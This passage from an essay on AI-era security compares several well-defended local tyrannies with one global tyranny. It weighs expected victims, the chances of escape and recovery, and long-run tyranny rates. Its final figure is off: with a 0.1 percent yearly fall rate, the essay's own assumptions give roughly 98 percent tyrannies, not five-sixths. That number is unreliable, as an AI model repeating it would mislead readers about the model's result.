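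Buterin admits that liability and the pause both have gaps and would work only temporarily. He thinks that whatever requires a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years, so the defenses would have to be ready by then.

### Many local tyrannies or one global one?

Strong defenses may protect some dictators, but weak ones could let a single dictator conquer everyone, so we have to compare the two outcomes. Buterin clearly fears global conquest more. Blockchain Commons' *Sanctuary Exodus* discusses his March 2026 proposal for "sanctuary technologies", which are meant partly to prevent the winner of any struggle from gaining total victory.

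Counting expected victims doesn't settle the matter in his favor. Suppose the world has twenty countries of 400 million people each. If five become tyrannies that nobody can remove, they oppress 2 billion people. A global tyranny would oppress all 8 billion, so if easy attack had a 25 percent chance of leading to one, the expected number of victims would be the same. Caplan puts the probability of a lasting world tyranny at only 5 percent, and 80,000 Hours puts it below 1 percent, though neither assumes a world where attack is unusually easy. At 5 percent, the five local tyrannies would have five times as many expected victims as the global one.

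The case against global tyranny is stronger when we consider escape and recovery.

| | Five local tyrannies | One global tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 2 billion | 8 billion |
| Escape | possible if the ruler opens the border and another country admits people | nowhere on Earth to go |
| Recovery | free countries can shelter exiles, apply pressure and show that life can be better | has to come from within |

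Some people think a monopoly on power might be tolerable anyway. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* considers a world in which the American and Chinese governments control all advanced AI. If AI made goods extremely cheap, even slightly generous rulers could give everyone a very good life. If some rulers were less generous, the generous ones could protect ordinary people by threatening to retaliate, much as North Korea uses its nuclear weapons to deter an American attack.

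A commenter replied that many powerful people enjoy dominating others more than helping them, and that nobody should count on being allowed to leave. North Korea is also a poor example, since its weapons protect the regime while its people have nothing to threaten the government with. This second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the character of a few rulers whom nobody can replace.

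The commenter also welcomes cheap offensive weapons because they give the masses power over their rulers, as guns once let peasants kill knights. But a peasant could shoot a knight without killing the rest of the village, whereas an engineered plague would kill the masses too, and probably more of them than their rulers, who could afford better shelters.

Local tyrannies could become a global problem even if none of them conquered anyone. Suppose each free country has a 0.5 percent chance per year of becoming a tyranny, and strong defenses ensure that no tyranny ever falls. About 61 percent of the countries that started free would still be free after a century, but only 8 percent after five centuries. Eventually there would be no free country left to escape to.

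If tyrannies can fall, free countries don't have to disappear. If each tyranny has a 1 percent chance of ending per year, about a third of countries would be tyrannies in the long run. If the chance is 0.1 percent, about five-sixths would be. A world of separate, well-defended countries is therefore much better than a global tyranny only if people can still free themselves from within. Privacy tools and uncensored internet access would help them do that, while automated police would make it harder.
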